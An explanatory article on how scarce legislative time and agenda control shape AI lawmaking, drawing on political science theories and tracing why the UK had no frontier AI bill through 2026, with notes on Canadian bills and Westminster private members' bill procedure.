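# Legislative Time and Agenda Control in AI Lawmaking

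## Why legislative time is scarce and who controls it

Legislatures make law by debating and voting, and both take time. The hours in which the whole chamber can debate and vote are called floor time, or plenary time in the European Parliament. In most national parliaments, members propose far more bills than the whole chamber could debate, so someone has to choose among them. Political scientists use the term agenda control for the power to decide which bills get floor time, or to keep a bill from getting any.

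A legislator who wants a law on some harm from artificial intelligence (AI) competes for those hours with colleagues who want laws on housing, policing or tax. The same legislator also competes with colleagues who care about a different AI harm. Seven kinds of harm recur in the debates:

- **Sexual deepfakes of adults:** sexual or nude images of a real person that someone has made or altered with AI without that person's consent. Often the maker uses a nudification tool, software that turns an ordinary picture of a person into a fake nude one.
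- **AI-made child sexual abuse material.**
- **Chatbots used by children,** including chatbots that hold sexual conversations with them or encourage self-harm.
- **Election deepfakes:** fake recordings or pictures of candidates and officials.
- **Use of people's creative work or likeness,** for example to train a model or to imitate a singer's voice.
- **Automated decisions about people,** such as who gets a job interview, a loan or a benefit.
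- **Dangers from frontier AI,** the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

### One bill in three legislatures

A short bill on chatbots used by children might require companies that offer companion chatbots to check their users' ages and block sexual conversation with anyone under 18.

In the UK, a minister can introduce this bill only if colleagues agree to include it in the government's programme, the list of bills it intends to pass in a session. A session is the period, usually a year or more, within which a bill must normally finish all its stages. If ministers decline, a backbencher (a member who is neither a minister nor an opposition spokesperson) can introduce the same text. A bill from any legislator who is not a minister is called a private member's bill. Introducing one takes almost no debating time, but second reading, the debate on the bill's principle, needs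 hours in the House of Commons, and the government schedules nearly all of the time there. Private members get certain Fridays, and a lottery called the ballot decides whose bills get priority on those days.

After second reading, a small committee goes through the text line by line. The government proposes a timetable for its own bills, and its majority approves it. The bill then returns to the floor for report stage, where the Speaker selects amendments for debate, and for third reading. The House of Lords repeats these stages under looser rules. It has no comparable timetable for cutting debate short, so peers can press an amendment that the Commons never reached. If the two houses disagree, ministers have to find Commons time to settle the difference. Bills still unfinished at prorogation, the formal end of the session, fall unless a carry-over decision lets them continue in the next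 session. A backbencher who gets no Friday debating time can also look for a vehicle, a bill already moving through the legislature to which members can add an unrelated or loosely related measure.

Any member of the US Congress can introduce the chatbot bill too. In the House of Representatives it would go to a committee, probably Energy and Commerce, whose chair decides whether to hold a hearing and whether to schedule a vote on reporting the bill, which means sending it to the full House. A contested bill usually also needs a special rule from the Rules Committee, which sets the terms of debate. The Speaker and the majority leader decide whether and when the bill comes up. In the Senate the majority leader chooses which bills to call up, but a single senator can use up a lot of time. Leaders therefore seek unanimous consent, which passes a bill without debate if no senator objects, or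 the sixty votes needed to end debate. Both chambers must pass the same text before the two-year Congress ends, and then the president must sign it or both chambers must override a veto. A sponsor whose bill stalls may try to attach it to a must-pass bill, such as the annual defence authorisation, that Congress is expected to pass because the consequences of failure would be so serious.

In the EU the bill could not start in Parliament, because the right of initiative, the power to propose legislation formally, belongs almost entirely to the European Commission, the EU's executive. If the Commission proposes a chatbot regulation, a parliamentary committee appoints a rapporteur, the member who drafts the committee's position. The Conference of Presidents, made up of Parliament's president and the leaders of its political groups, draws up the draft plenary agenda. In the Council, where national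 ministers sit, the government that holds the six-month rotating presidency largely decides how much meeting time the proposal gets. Negotiators from the three institutions usually agree a common text in closed meetings called trilogues, and Parliament and Council then vote on it. The proposal does not expire at the end of an annual session, though the Commission can withdraw it.

### Why chambers of equals give a few members control

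Members of these chambers have one vote each, yet a few of them decide what the rest will vote on. Gary Cox, in *La organización de las legislaturas democráticas*, the Spanish edition of a 2008 handbook chapter, explains this by imagining a legislature where no member has this privilege, which he calls the legislative state of nature. In it, a bill becomes law only after formal motions and votes in the full chamber, a majority carries a motion, and the chamber is very short of time. Every member has the same chance to propose a motion and an unlimited right to speak on anyone else's.

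When members want to pass more bills than the hours allow, delay becomes an advantage. One member can hold up a bill by talking, and nobody can make that member stop. It then makes sense for everyone to delay until the others give way, so a bill needs near-unanimous support even though the formal rule is a majority. Trading votes helps less than it might, because whoever benefits first can break the promise. Members also have a reason to spend floor time on impressing voters, since the speaker gets the whole benefit of a speech while everybody shares the lost hours.

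Cox considers two partial remedies. If a chamber gave some members priority in proposing bills but left everyone's power of delay alone, the others would prolong debate until time for the priority bills ran out. If it only let a majority close debate, obstruction would end, but members would still compete for the same scarce time. He conjectures that busy legislatures therefore curb the ordinary member's power to delay and also create offices with special power over the agenda. His supporting cases are the House of Commons in the nineteenth century, the US House at the end of that century, and France's change to the Fifth Republic. These fit well, though they are the cases he knows best.

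If he is right, the views of a few office-holders matter more than the number of members who worry about children and chatbots. An ordinary member has to win over one of those office-holders or make do with whatever powers to obstruct the rules still allow.

Control of legislative time varies by country. Herbert Döring, in *Parliaments and Majority Rule in Western Europe*, treated time as a scarce resource and ranked 18 parliaments, under the rules of the 1980s, by how firmly the government controlled the plenary agenda. The UK and Ireland ranked highest because the government alone set the agenda. The Netherlands ranked last because the chamber itself decided. Most countries in between used some steering committee of party leaders, and the government's influence over the outcome varied. In the House of Commons of that period, the government determined the business on roughly 170 days a year,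 the opposition chose the subject on 20 days, and private members had some Fridays.

Döring then tested whether the different kinds of control go together, using rank correlations, where 1 means that two orderings of countries are identical and 0 means that they are unrelated. Governments with more control of the plenary agenda also tended to have more power to cut short the final debate on a bill (a correlation of 0.82) and more control of committee timetables (0.57). He also tested whether governments whose bills lapse quickly have firmer control of the agenda to compensate. British ministers had both the short deadline and the firm control, but the correlation across Western Europe was zero.

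A chamber that controls its own agenda may still keep most of its members' motions off it. He reports that Swiss MPs moved 426 individual motions between the winter of 1987 and the summer of 1990, and 35 of them reached the agenda. He also notes that the British government had less control in practice than its formal power suggests, because an opposition that cannot win votes can still waste hours, which gives ministers a reason to bargain with it.

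Coalitions divide control further. König, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Agenda Control and Timing of Bill Initiation*, start with a minister whose bill needs a partner party's approval in parliament. The minister learns only as the term goes on whether the partner will cooperate.

Döring's ranking implies that in a system like Britain's, the order of AI legislation will closely follow ministers' priorities. Legislation on a harm they take up can move fast, while a harm they pass over may get no more than a Friday debate. Where party leaders share control of the agenda, a bill's sponsor has more people to approach and satisfy.

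### Blocking a bill and advancing one

Agenda control includes negative power, which keeps a bill off the floor, and positive power, which gets it there. Different people often hold the two. In *Setting the Agenda*, Cox and McCubbins base a theory of the US House on this distinction and argue that the majority party relies first of all on the power to block.

Blocking matters so much because it lets majority-party leaders stop a bill that would pass if it came to a vote. Suppose 0 on a scale means no duties on chatbot companies and 10 means a complete ban on use by minors. The law is now at 0, and a bill proposes 6. The median member of the House, with as many colleagues on one side as on the other, also wants 6. If members vote for whichever outcome is closer to what they want, they will vote yes if their ideal is above 3, and the bill will pass. But if the median member of the majority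 party wants 2, most of that party would rather stay at 0 than go to 6, so its leaders have good reason to keep the bill from a vote they would lose.

The theory is attractive because nobody in this example has to pressure anyone into voting against their own opinion. Earlier accounts of party power depended on leaders' ability to hold their members together in votes, which American parties often struggle to do. Cox and McCubbins's theory requires only that a chair refuse to schedule a hearing, a committee vote not to report a bill, the Rules Committee withhold a special rule, or the Speaker delay. In principle the full House can overrule each of these decisions, but the theory assumes that doing so usually takes too much time and trouble to be worthwhile.

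A majority party trusts its leaders to push bills forward only when its members broadly agree, but it wants vetoes even when they are divided. *Setting the Agenda* therefore treats the negative power as unconditional, meaning that leaders use it however united or divided the party is. The book quotes the Republican Speaker Dennis Hastert, who said in 2003 that he did not "feel comfortable scheduling any controversial legislation" until he had the votes on his own side.

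The main evidence is that the majority seldom loses. Cox reports that since 1890 the majority party in either chamber of Congress has failed to stop a measure it opposed in well under 5 percent of cases. This does not show that the rules are the cause. Other political scientists have found that House majorities often fail to control the floor agenda. They have also found that Senate majorities block measures about as effectively as House majorities do, although the House rules favour the majority far more. Something besides formal procedure must explain part of the majority's success.

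Cox also distinguishes legislatures by when agenda power is used. In some, a bill faces many early vetoes and can disappear before most members have heard of it. In others, the strong power comes late, when someone presents the chamber with a final take-it-or-leave-it text. US House committees exercise the early kind of power, and EU trilogues look much like the late kind.

Bills on a new subject are unusually vulnerable to blocking. Blocking a bill preserves the status quo, which for a new subject is no law at all, so anyone who prefers an unregulated AI industry needs to control only one stage at which bills can be stopped. The theory predicts early laws on harms that hardly divide the majority party and long delays on harms that do, even when most of the chamber would vote for a bill. Sexual deepfakes seem to be the first kind of harm and frontier AI the second.

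### Deadlines that force a vote

Much of the agenda is not chosen by leaders. Adler and Wilkerson complain in *Congress and the Politics of Problem Solving* that most theories of Congress leave out scarcity. In a standard model, any law that enough members want to change gets changed at once, as if there were always time.

Congress faces compulsory issues, which it can hardly avoid, and discretionary ones, which it may take up or leave. This distinction goes back to Jack Walker's 1977 study of the Senate, which placed the chamber's business on a scale from required to chosen. Annual spending bills and programmes that need regular renewal are at the required end, followed by crises such as a terrorist attack or a massive oil spill. Items that senators pick freely are at the other end. Walker argued that there are far fewer of these because required business takes up most of the Senate's time.

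An expiring law forces a vote because it lapses if Congress does nothing, while a permanent law stays as it is. Adler and Wilkerson (2013) make this argument in *Agenda Scarcity, Problem Solving, and Temporary Legislation*, using the term "reversion point" for the state of affairs that follows from inaction. In December 2010, the Bush-era tax cuts were two weeks from expiring, so opponents of the details of an extension could not simply wait. Congress extended the cuts, with most Democrats and most Republicans in both chambers voting in favor.

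To measure how much business is of this kind, the two authors searched bill titles and summaries for words such as "reauthorize". The search flagged about a thousand bills in each Congress, which they then inspected one by one to remove false matches, according to *Assignment of Bills across Issue Types* (2013), an appendix to their book. Recurring issues made up a substantial part of the House agenda at every stage they examined: bills introduced, bills passed and recorded votes.

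On this account, party control still shapes a law's content after a problem has put the issue on the agenda. In 2003 a Republican Congress expanded Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, to help with the rising price of prescription drugs. Adler and Wilkerson argue that rising prices put the issue on the agenda, since pollsters had warned the party about the coming election. The Republican majority then shaped the content, including a ban on federal negotiation of drug prices.

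At first, almost no AI legislation was compulsory. If Congress does nothing about companion chatbots, no programme closes and no agency loses its budget. On this theory, AI bills should mostly wait unless an event is so shocking that action becomes politically necessary, or a sponsor attaches the proposal to a bill that has to pass. Attaching proposals to such bills has probably become more important as Congress has shifted to fewer, longer laws. Adler and Wilkerson report that it passed about 750 laws per two-year term in the 1940s and 1950s and about 450 in the 1990s and 2000s, while the number of pages rose from around 2,600 to well over 6,000.

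The shortage of deadlines is also temporary, because the first AI laws contain their own. The EU's AI Act of 2024 set dates for its duties to begin, most of them in August 2026. Such a date works much like an expiry date, because things change even if legislators do nothing. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a paper on AI governance, cites Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the AI Omnibus, which already amends the Act, and Colorado's repeal and replacement of its own AI statute. Changes to existing AI law may therefore compete for legislative time with proposals on harms that no law yet covers.

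### Why attention arrives all at once

Deadlines explain the predictable part of the agenda, but not why legislators neglect a problem for years and then want to act on it within weeks.

Jones and Baumgartner (2005), in *The Politics of Attention*, point out that interest groups, agencies, researchers and journalists give policymakers more information than they can use. Policymakers have limited capacity to sort it and decide what comes first. Legislative inaction is therefore seldom due to a lack of information, and one more report on an AI harm may change very little.

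Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006), in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, describe two ways a political system handles problems. Most issues usually stay with small communities of specialists. Thousands of these communities can work in parallel, making modest adjustments and tending to resist large ones. Congress and the president can handle only a few prominent issues at once, more or less one after another. When an issue reaches them, new participants join and describe the problem in new terms, and each response draws further attention. Policy can then change suddenly after a long period of stability, a pattern called punctuated equilibrium.

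Their example is crime in the United States. In the late 1960s, press coverage of crime, the share of Americans who named it the country's most important problem, and the number of congressional hearings on it all rose together. Congress passed a major crime act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Then the three trends diverged, and specialists took the subject over again. They say they cannot tell which of the three was the primary cause.

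John Kingdon's 1984 theory concentrates on the moment of change. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, summarise it as three streams that run more or less independently: the problems that people want policymakers to notice, the available ideas and draft solutions, and the political conditions. A policy window is a short period in which someone, often a policy entrepreneur, can join the three. Policy entrepreneurs have worked on a proposal for years and can present it as the answer to whatever has just gone wrong. The theory is still in regular use. Signé (2026), in *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, starts from the same limits on attention and resources to ask why some ideas become policy and others fail.

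Both theories predict that AI legislation will come in bursts. Years of specialist discussion about chatbots and children would produce little, and then a widely reported death might produce a dozen bills in a month. Baumgartner and colleagues would add that a proposal that fails in Congress may succeed in the states. Kingdon's theory also implies that the order of legislation need not follow the severity of the harms. Legislators can address a lesser harm first if it has a finished draft bill and a willing minister, because attention will have moved elsewhere before anyone has drafted a bill for the greater harm. Attention also doesn't create floor time, so a policy window helps the chatbot bill only if whoever controls the agenda schedules time for it before the window closes.

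Kingdon's account is hard to test, and it is easy to identify a policy window after a law has passed. DeLeo and colleagues quote an earlier review that found researchers used his terms without shared definitions. DeLeo's team counted 334 articles that applied the framework between 2014 and 2022, about two thirds of them on health, governance or the environment. Technology was one of many small subjects in the rest, so there is little direct evidence yet on how well the theory works for a field like AI.

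## Getting AI into the government's legislative programme

In a Westminster parliament, a minister who wants a new law on AI has to persuade other ministers before persuading parliament. The government controls most floor time, so departments compete with each other for it, in private and often many months before anyone outside government sees the result.

### How a cabinet fills its programme

The Cabinet Office describes the British procedure in its *Guide to Making Legislation*. Before a session starts, the Leader of the House of Commons, the minister in charge of government business there, asks departments which bills they want. A cabinet committee, for many years called the Parliamentary Business and Legislation Committee, then compares the bids on four points:

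- whether the bill is necessary, or whether regulations under an existing act, or a step that needs no legislation, would do the job
- how closely it fits the government's political priorities
- how far the department has got in working out the policy
- whether the department has published the bill in draft, or will do so, for MPs and peers to examine early.

The committee recommends a list of bills to the full cabinet. Departments usually ask for more bills than the session has time for, so a good bid can still be rejected.

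A department needs a place in the programme and, separately, agreement on the policy from the cabinet committee that handles the subject, where other ministers can object. Until the policy is agreed, the minister has nothing to give the drafters, even if the bill has a place, and a minister whose policy is agreed may still have to wait for one.

Once a bill has a place in the programme, the Office of the Parliamentary Counsel, the government's specialist drafters, assigns it a team. The department's lawyers send written instructions, the drafters turn them into clauses, and the legislation committee checks the finished text before a minister introduces it. The business managers (chiefly the leaders of the two houses and the chief whips) decide which house takes the bill first and which weeks it gets. They can delay it if the text is late.

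New Zealand's cabinet ranks bills more explicitly. It sorts them into priority categories, from bills that must pass within the year down to bills for which it expects only drafting instructions by year's end.

These criteria make a narrow AI offence much easier to bid for than a general AI law. A ban on nudification tools needs a definition, a penalty and perhaps a few exceptions, whereas a frontier AI bill must specify which models it covers, who may inspect them, what companies must report and whether anyone can stop a release. Several departments will care about these choices, and each can slow the bid.

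### A promise in 2024 and no bill in 2026

The British government announces its legislative programme in the King's Speech, which ministers write and the monarch reads out at the start of a session. Jones (2026), in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*, traces how the Labour Party's commitment on AI weakened. Its 2024 election manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In the King's Speech that July, the new government said only that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", without committing to a bill or to acting in that session.

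No AI bill appeared during the session, which lasted 21 months. When peers asked about one in November 2025, the minister said that the government did not speculate on legislation ahead of future sessions, and could not confirm the timing of any such bill (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, 2025). Kanishka Narayan, then a junior technology minister, used the same wording in a written answer in January 2026 (Narayan, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). He also set out the government's general position that data protection, competition and equality law already apply to AI, and that most AI systems are best regulated at the point of use by the regulator for each sector.

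The next King's Speech came on 13 May 2026. The Institute for Government's *Ten things we learned from the King's Speech 2026* (2026) counts 37 bills, including seven carried over and three in draft. It found only three larger programmes since 1997: Tony Blair's 50 bills in 2005, Boris Johnson's 38 in 2022 and Keir Starmer's 40 in 2024. The 2026 programme had no AI bill, though Jones lists digital subjects across it, including cybersecurity, health data, digital identity and facial recognition.

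Ministers under Starmer never introduced a frontier AI safety bill, so there was none to fall at prorogation. The promise of one lapsed late in his premiership, when ministers left it out of the second programme. A new minister who wants to revive it has no bill from the old session to reintroduce and has to start again with a bid.

In the same sentence of the manifesto, the party had also promised to ban the creation of sexually explicit deepfakes. By January 2026 parliament had passed a law making it an offence to create intimate images without consent, and Narayan said ministers were signing the order to bring it into force and would also legislate against nudification apps. The party kept this promise, which needed a few clauses in a larger bill, but made no progress on the other AI promise, which needed its own bill and a decision about who would supervise some of the world's richest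 companies.

Peers kept asking about AI legislation. Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 4th June 2026* (2026) records one peer attacking a "wait-and-see, voluntary, partial, piecemeal approach" and calling for an AI bill covering every sector. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister answered another question on AI legislation on 16 July by pointing to the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, and to a planned regulation for growth bill. The minister presented that bill as a way to get more growth from AI, which is quite different from imposing binding rules on AI developers.

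### A new prime minister and two committee reports

Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in July 2026 and broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which would have been the natural one to bid for an AI bill. Peers asked an urgent question about the decision, and Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* (2026) reports that the question put pressure on the new administration to clarify its AI strategy and funding.

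Reorganising departments usually causes delays, since officials have to sort out who is responsible for what. But AI also gained a stronger advocate on 20 July, when Narayan became minister for AI in both the Cabinet Office and the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, with the right to attend cabinet. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) welcomed the promotion and the fact that Narayan had kept the brief.

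That report, published on 14 September, was the first of two that autumn to call for legislation. The committee, made up of MPs and peers, had held ten evidence sessions and received more than 70 written submissions. It was worried about profiling of prisoners, disciplinary action against workers, facial recognition, sexual deepfakes, and AI developers passing liability to the businesses that use their systems. It asked for a dedicated AI bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses.

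The second report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), came out on 18 November and focused on frontier AI. The committee noted that the UK has no legislative framework for it. The AI Security Institute is not a regulator and sees new models before release only when companies let it. The committee listed ten gaps, including the lack of statutory access to models, compulsory incident reporting and any power to restrict or halt deployment. It proposed a package of measures, including targeted legislation, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm and an international convention. Seven of the committee's eleven members were Labour MPs, so the government could not dismiss the report as an opposition attack.

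Neither committee can bring a bill to the floor. The government must reply to each, normally within two months, but it missed the 14 November deadline for the human rights report. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) dates the reply to 20 November and says it stressed the continuing role of existing regulators. On 1 December, however, campaigners were still complaining in the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) that no reply had appeared.

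The two committees also wanted different bills. The first would have covered employers, police forces and prisons across the country, while the second would have applied mainly to a small number of AI developers. The peer who spoke in June wanted an even broader bill. Calls for "an AI bill" can therefore seem more united than they are, and a minister preparing a bid still has to choose which harms to cover.

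### International agreement first

Burnham gave his most detailed answer on 30 November 2026 to the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of Commons select committees. Days earlier, a cyberattack had hit the Department for Work and Pensions' computer systems, and he said AI tools had enabled it. In the Liaison Committee's *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (2026), he read from a letter in which the AI Security Institute warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though it called this highly uncertain.

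Burnham proposed four principles: human control of AI, openness from developers about risks and incidents, independent checking, and the use of AI for good purposes. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) adds that Britain, which chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027, will seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. At home, Burnham will chair a new cabinet committee on AI, and the government will pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, carried over from the previous session. He also wrote to the Liaison Committee that day (*PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI*, 2026).

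When the MPs asked about a dedicated AI bill, Burnham indicated that common international principles should come before more national legislation, according to Business Quarter. He accepted that the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill did not fully address AI's wider problems, and that governments might need to start work on safeguards before the G20 summit in November 2027. He gave no timetable for an AI bill.

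There is a reasonable case for this order. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee itself noted that American and Chinese firms, outside UK jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. A British law on how companies train them would therefore miss most of the training. A common standard would also spare companies from meeting different rules in each country. Burnham, the prime minister, told the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, that people in the AI companies wanted intervention and that even they were becoming worried about the lack of guardrails (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

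According to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), Narayan had argued at that autumn's Labour Party conference that Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than people, and that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He said he was not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, told the online publication Tech Policy Press that Narayan's copyright claim overstated the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a civil claim from the owners, but the law does not ban training itself.

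Even if Narayan were right about training, the argument would not apply to most of the committee's proposals. Foreign companies sell their models in Britain, and parliament could impose duties on those sellers, such as reporting serious incidents or giving inspectors access before a release.

The international route could also delay a bill. The current session began in May 2026, so if it lasts about a year, the next King's Speech will come several months before the November 2027 summit. Departments will have submitted their bids even earlier. A bill that waits for the Compact would therefore miss that programme, unless ministers prepare it in advance or add it partway through the session. The following session might begin in 2028, and the next general election is due by August 2029. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan also needs the support of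 the United States and China, which gives both governments some influence over when a British bill starts.

### Was time really the obstacle?

A bill can be missing from the legislative programme for several reasons at once, and outsiders do not see the bids for a place in it. They can still use the dates and public statements to rule out some explanations and weaken others.

Shortage of time did play a part. Seven bills were still unfinished after a 21-month session and took up places in the next one. The Institute for Government describes Starmer as making room for almost every department despite the limited time. Other business also had firmer deadlines, and AI had none comparable. For example, ministers wanted the NHS Modernisation Bill passed by March 2027 so that they could merge NHS England, which runs the health service, into the health department at the start of the financial year.

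The shortage of parliamentary time explains why the government had to leave something out, but not why it left the AI bill out of two very large programmes that both had plenty of digital legislation. Ministers could also have published the AI bill in draft, and the government listed three other draft bills in May 2026. A draft needs no second reading or report stage and hardly any floor time, so it would have been the obvious compromise if time in the chamber had been the main problem. The lack of a draft suggests that ministers had not settled the policy or did not want to show it. When Narayan and Burnham defended the lack of a bill, they cited existing law, copyright and the need for international agreement, and did not blame the parliamentary timetable.

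The evidence for disagreement among ministers is weaker. Breese describes a government struggling to agree how far the rules should go. In September Byrne wrote to Narayan about the government's approach to AI regulation, and Narayan (2026) replied that he had not sent cabinet colleagues a letter on the subject the week before, only published an article in *The Times*. He said the government was still considering every kind of intervention. The exchange may be a sign of an argument inside government, but it proves little. There is a better documented case on a related subject, online child exploitation. Jess Phillips could not get her measures into the programme while she was a minister, and she resigned in May 2026, citing her difficulty in getting the government to legislate.

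Starmer's government left the bill out two months before Burnham took over, so the change of prime minister can't explain the original omission, though it may have slowed a revival. Peter Kyle's move to another department in September 2025 could matter more, because he was the technology secretary who had planned the bill. Bills depend on continuity among ministers. The Institute for Government credits the government's relatively quick progress on energy to Ed Miliband, a committed minister who had thought about his approach for a long time.

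The remaining explanation is deliberate delay, for which the evidence is stronger. *The Guardian* reported in February 2025, citing unnamed Labour sources, that ministers had held the bill back to stay in step with the Trump administration. In June 2025 it reported that they wanted a wider bill that also covered copyright and would not be ready before the next King's Speech. Burnham's policy in November 2026 was openly to wait. Such delay need not be in bad faith, since a government may sincerely think that a British law passed before an international agreement would be weaker or need rewriting. Critics are unpersuaded, and Khan (2026) objects in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* that "principles are not laws".

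Lack of parliamentary time looks like a secondary cause of the absence of an AI bill from the programme. Even if the business managers had found ten free days in December 2026, Burnham would have had no AI bill to put in them, and he had said he wanted agreement abroad first. The new cabinet committee may help with the policy, since the prime minister will chair it and can settle disputes, but it would still have to produce a bill that could win a place in the programme.

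### What Canada's government chose

Canada has a similar system, in which cabinet approves a policy and authorises drafting, and the government's leader in the House of Commons manages the timetable. In 2026 its government chose two narrower subjects, election deepfakes (Bill C-25) and duties on chatbot companies (Bill C-34). Both are government bills, because the House reserves numbers up to C-200 for those and gives private members' bills higher ones. They therefore have a claim on government time that a backbencher's bill on the same harm would lack.

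LEGISinfo, the Canadian parliament's public record of legislation, lists the stages that C-34 has completed, which the bill's number does not show. Anyone relying on the chatbot duties should check there whether the bill has received royal assent, the final step in becoming law, and when each duty begins.

Canada's earlier and more general bill, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. The two later bills, on elections and chatbots, fit the way a cabinet chooses legislation. Governments revise election law fairly often, and the next election sets a deadline that voters and MPs both understand. Chatbot duties protect identifiable users and apply to identifiable companies. Frontier AI has no deadline and, so far, no obvious group of victims, so it is harder to argue that a bill must come this year. Two bills are too few to show that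 this reasoning drove the choice, and Canadian ministers may simply have cared more about these harms.

### How to read "when parliamentary time allows"

British ministers often say that they will legislate "when parliamentary time allows". They are not supposed to promise a bill for a particular session before the legislation committee has agreed to it, so they use this phrase to support a change without promising a date.

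The phrase is misleading if read literally, because the government allocates most of the time it claims to be waiting for. It usually means that the minister accepts the case for a law but colleagues have not yet given it a place in the programme. The delay is sometimes innocent, since a small technical correction may have to wait years for a suitable bill. On a contested subject, the phrase can also be a polite way to put off a decision.

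On AI, ministers have used several other formulas, and some of them commit the government to even less.

| Wording | Where it comes from | What it commits the government to |
|---|---|---|
| "We will also legislate to criminalise nudification apps" | Narayan, January 2026 | A new offence, though without a named bill or date |
| "when parliamentary time allows" | Common ministerial formula | A law at some point, with no session attached |
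| "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" | King's Speech, July 2024 | An attempt to work out a law |
| "do not speculate on legislation ahead of future parliamentary Sessions" | Lords minister, November 2025 | Nothing, for or against |
| "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration" | Narayan, September 2026 | Nothing beyond further thought |

Ministers seldom say whether their department has bid for a bill, because governments keep cabinet committee business confidential. It is more useful to ask whether the policy is settled, which department is responsible, whether ministers will publish a draft and whether the measure needs its own bill. A lack of parliamentary time may well be the obstacle if the department has consulted, announced its decisions and published draft clauses, but if it has done none of this, more time would not produce a bill.

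## Private members' time in Westminster parliaments: rules and odds

A backbencher can still introduce a bill in the House of Commons on a subject that ministers have left out of their programme. The House normally sets aside 13 Fridays a session for private members' bills and sits from 9.30 am to 2.30 pm on each. That gives these bills 65 hours in total for all their stages on the Commons floor.

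### Joining the queue

The ballot gives a bill its best chance of a debate. It takes place on the second sitting Thursday of the session, according to UK Parliament's *Private Members' Bill (Ballot Bill)*. MPs enter only their names and can choose a subject and draft the bill later. The twenty winners pick dates for second reading in the order they were drawn.

The Institute for Government's *Private members' bills* explains that the first seven Fridays usually go to second readings, so the first seven MPs drawn in the ballot can each have the opening debate of a day. From the eighth Friday, the bills that have got furthest take priority, starting with any that the Lords have sent back with amendments. An MP drawn twelfth must therefore choose between second place on an early Friday, when the first debate may fill the day, and a later Friday, when a new bill has to wait behind those that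 are further along.

MPs who lose the ballot have two other routes. Under the ten minute rule, an MP makes a ten-minute speech for a bill after question time on a Tuesday or Wednesday, and one opponent may reply for the same length of time. The chamber is often still busy then, so the speech gets more attention than a Friday debate would. According to UK Parliament's *Private Members' Bill (under the Ten Minute Rule)*, these bills are often a way to voice an opinion "rather than a serious attempt to get a bill passed".

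An MP can introduce a presentation bill even more simply, by giving notice and formally presenting its title without a speech. The Hansard Society's *Parliament Matters Bulletin* (2024) found 78 presentation bills from 48 MPs on the order paper, the day's list of business, for one day in October 2024. Many such bills are never printed, because the House needs a text only if the bill is going to get a second reading.

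The House of Lords runs its own ballot for 25 bills, and other peers can introduce theirs after those have been introduced. A peer's bill gets through the Lords more easily than the Commons, where it arrives late in the session, after MPs' own bills have taken the Fridays.

### Stopping a bill without a vote

Opponents seldom need a majority to stop a private member's bill. Speeches on these bills have no time limit, so an MP who dislikes the chatbot bill can keep talking about it, or can talk at length about a harmless bill ahead of it. If the House is still debating the chatbot bill at 2.30, MPs say it has been "talked out", and the debate has to wait for another Friday and in practice is unlikely to resume.

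Supporters can end the debate with a closure motion only if at least 100 MPs vote for it. Most MPs spend Fridays in their constituencies, so one long speech can block a bill with 400 sympathisers if only 90 of them are present.

At 2.30, a clerk reads out the titles of the bills the House has not reached, and each can pass second reading without debate unless somebody shouts "object". In June 2018 Sir Christopher Chope objected to a bill by Wera Hobhouse that would have criminalised upskirting, which means taking pictures under someone's clothes without consent. McKee, in *Are private members' bills the best way to decide difficult issues?*, quotes the political scientist Daniel Gover as saying that the bill was eighth on the list that day and nobody should have expected it to be debated. The objection made the bill famous, and the government brought in its own, which became the Voyeurism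 (Offences) Act 2019. Government whips have since become less inclined to object to every undebated bill, and more bills now pass this way, though the Institute for Government still calls it rare.

A bill that survives second reading may also need a money resolution, which is the Commons' agreement to the public spending the bill would cause. Only ministers can move one, so they can block the bill by doing nothing. In the 2017–19 session, Afzal Khan's bill on constituency boundaries passed second reading, but ministers would not move the resolution, and his committee met week after week without being able to debate a clause. A private member's bill cannot have spending or taxation as its main purpose. These rules make it easier for a private member's bill on AI to create a criminal offence than a regulator, which would need money for staff.

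Ministers can be slow to advance even a bill they support. The Rare Cancers Bill passed second reading on 14 March 2025. According to UK Parliament's record of its stages, the money resolution came 108 days later, and the committee met two days after that. The bill took more than 16 months from introduction to royal assent. It would have had to move much faster in a session of the usual length, because private members' bills, unlike government bills, cannot be carried over to the next session, according to the Institute for Government's *What has happened to the assisted dying bill?*

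### Bills that departments write

Some ballot winners avoid most of these obstacles by accepting a handout bill, which a government department writes and offers to them. The bill usually makes a small change for which the government's own programme has no room. The MP gets a finished text that ministers will support, and the department gets its law without using government time.

An MP with an independent idea has much less help. Brazier and Fox (2011), in *Enhancing the role of backbench MPs*, reported that the leading ballot winners could claim £200 towards drafting, a sum the House had set in 1971. Government drafters often step in once a bill looks likely to pass, even if ministers are neutral on it. According to McKee, the parliamentary counsel Luke Norbury described this as a duty to keep the statute book workable. But the MP must first find a text good enough to get through second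 reading.

Handout bills make the ballot's success rate hard to interpret because the rate includes both bills that ministers wanted and bills they merely allowed. Anyone advising an MP on an AI bill should find out early whether the responsible department would draft it, or at least not object to it.

### The odds by route

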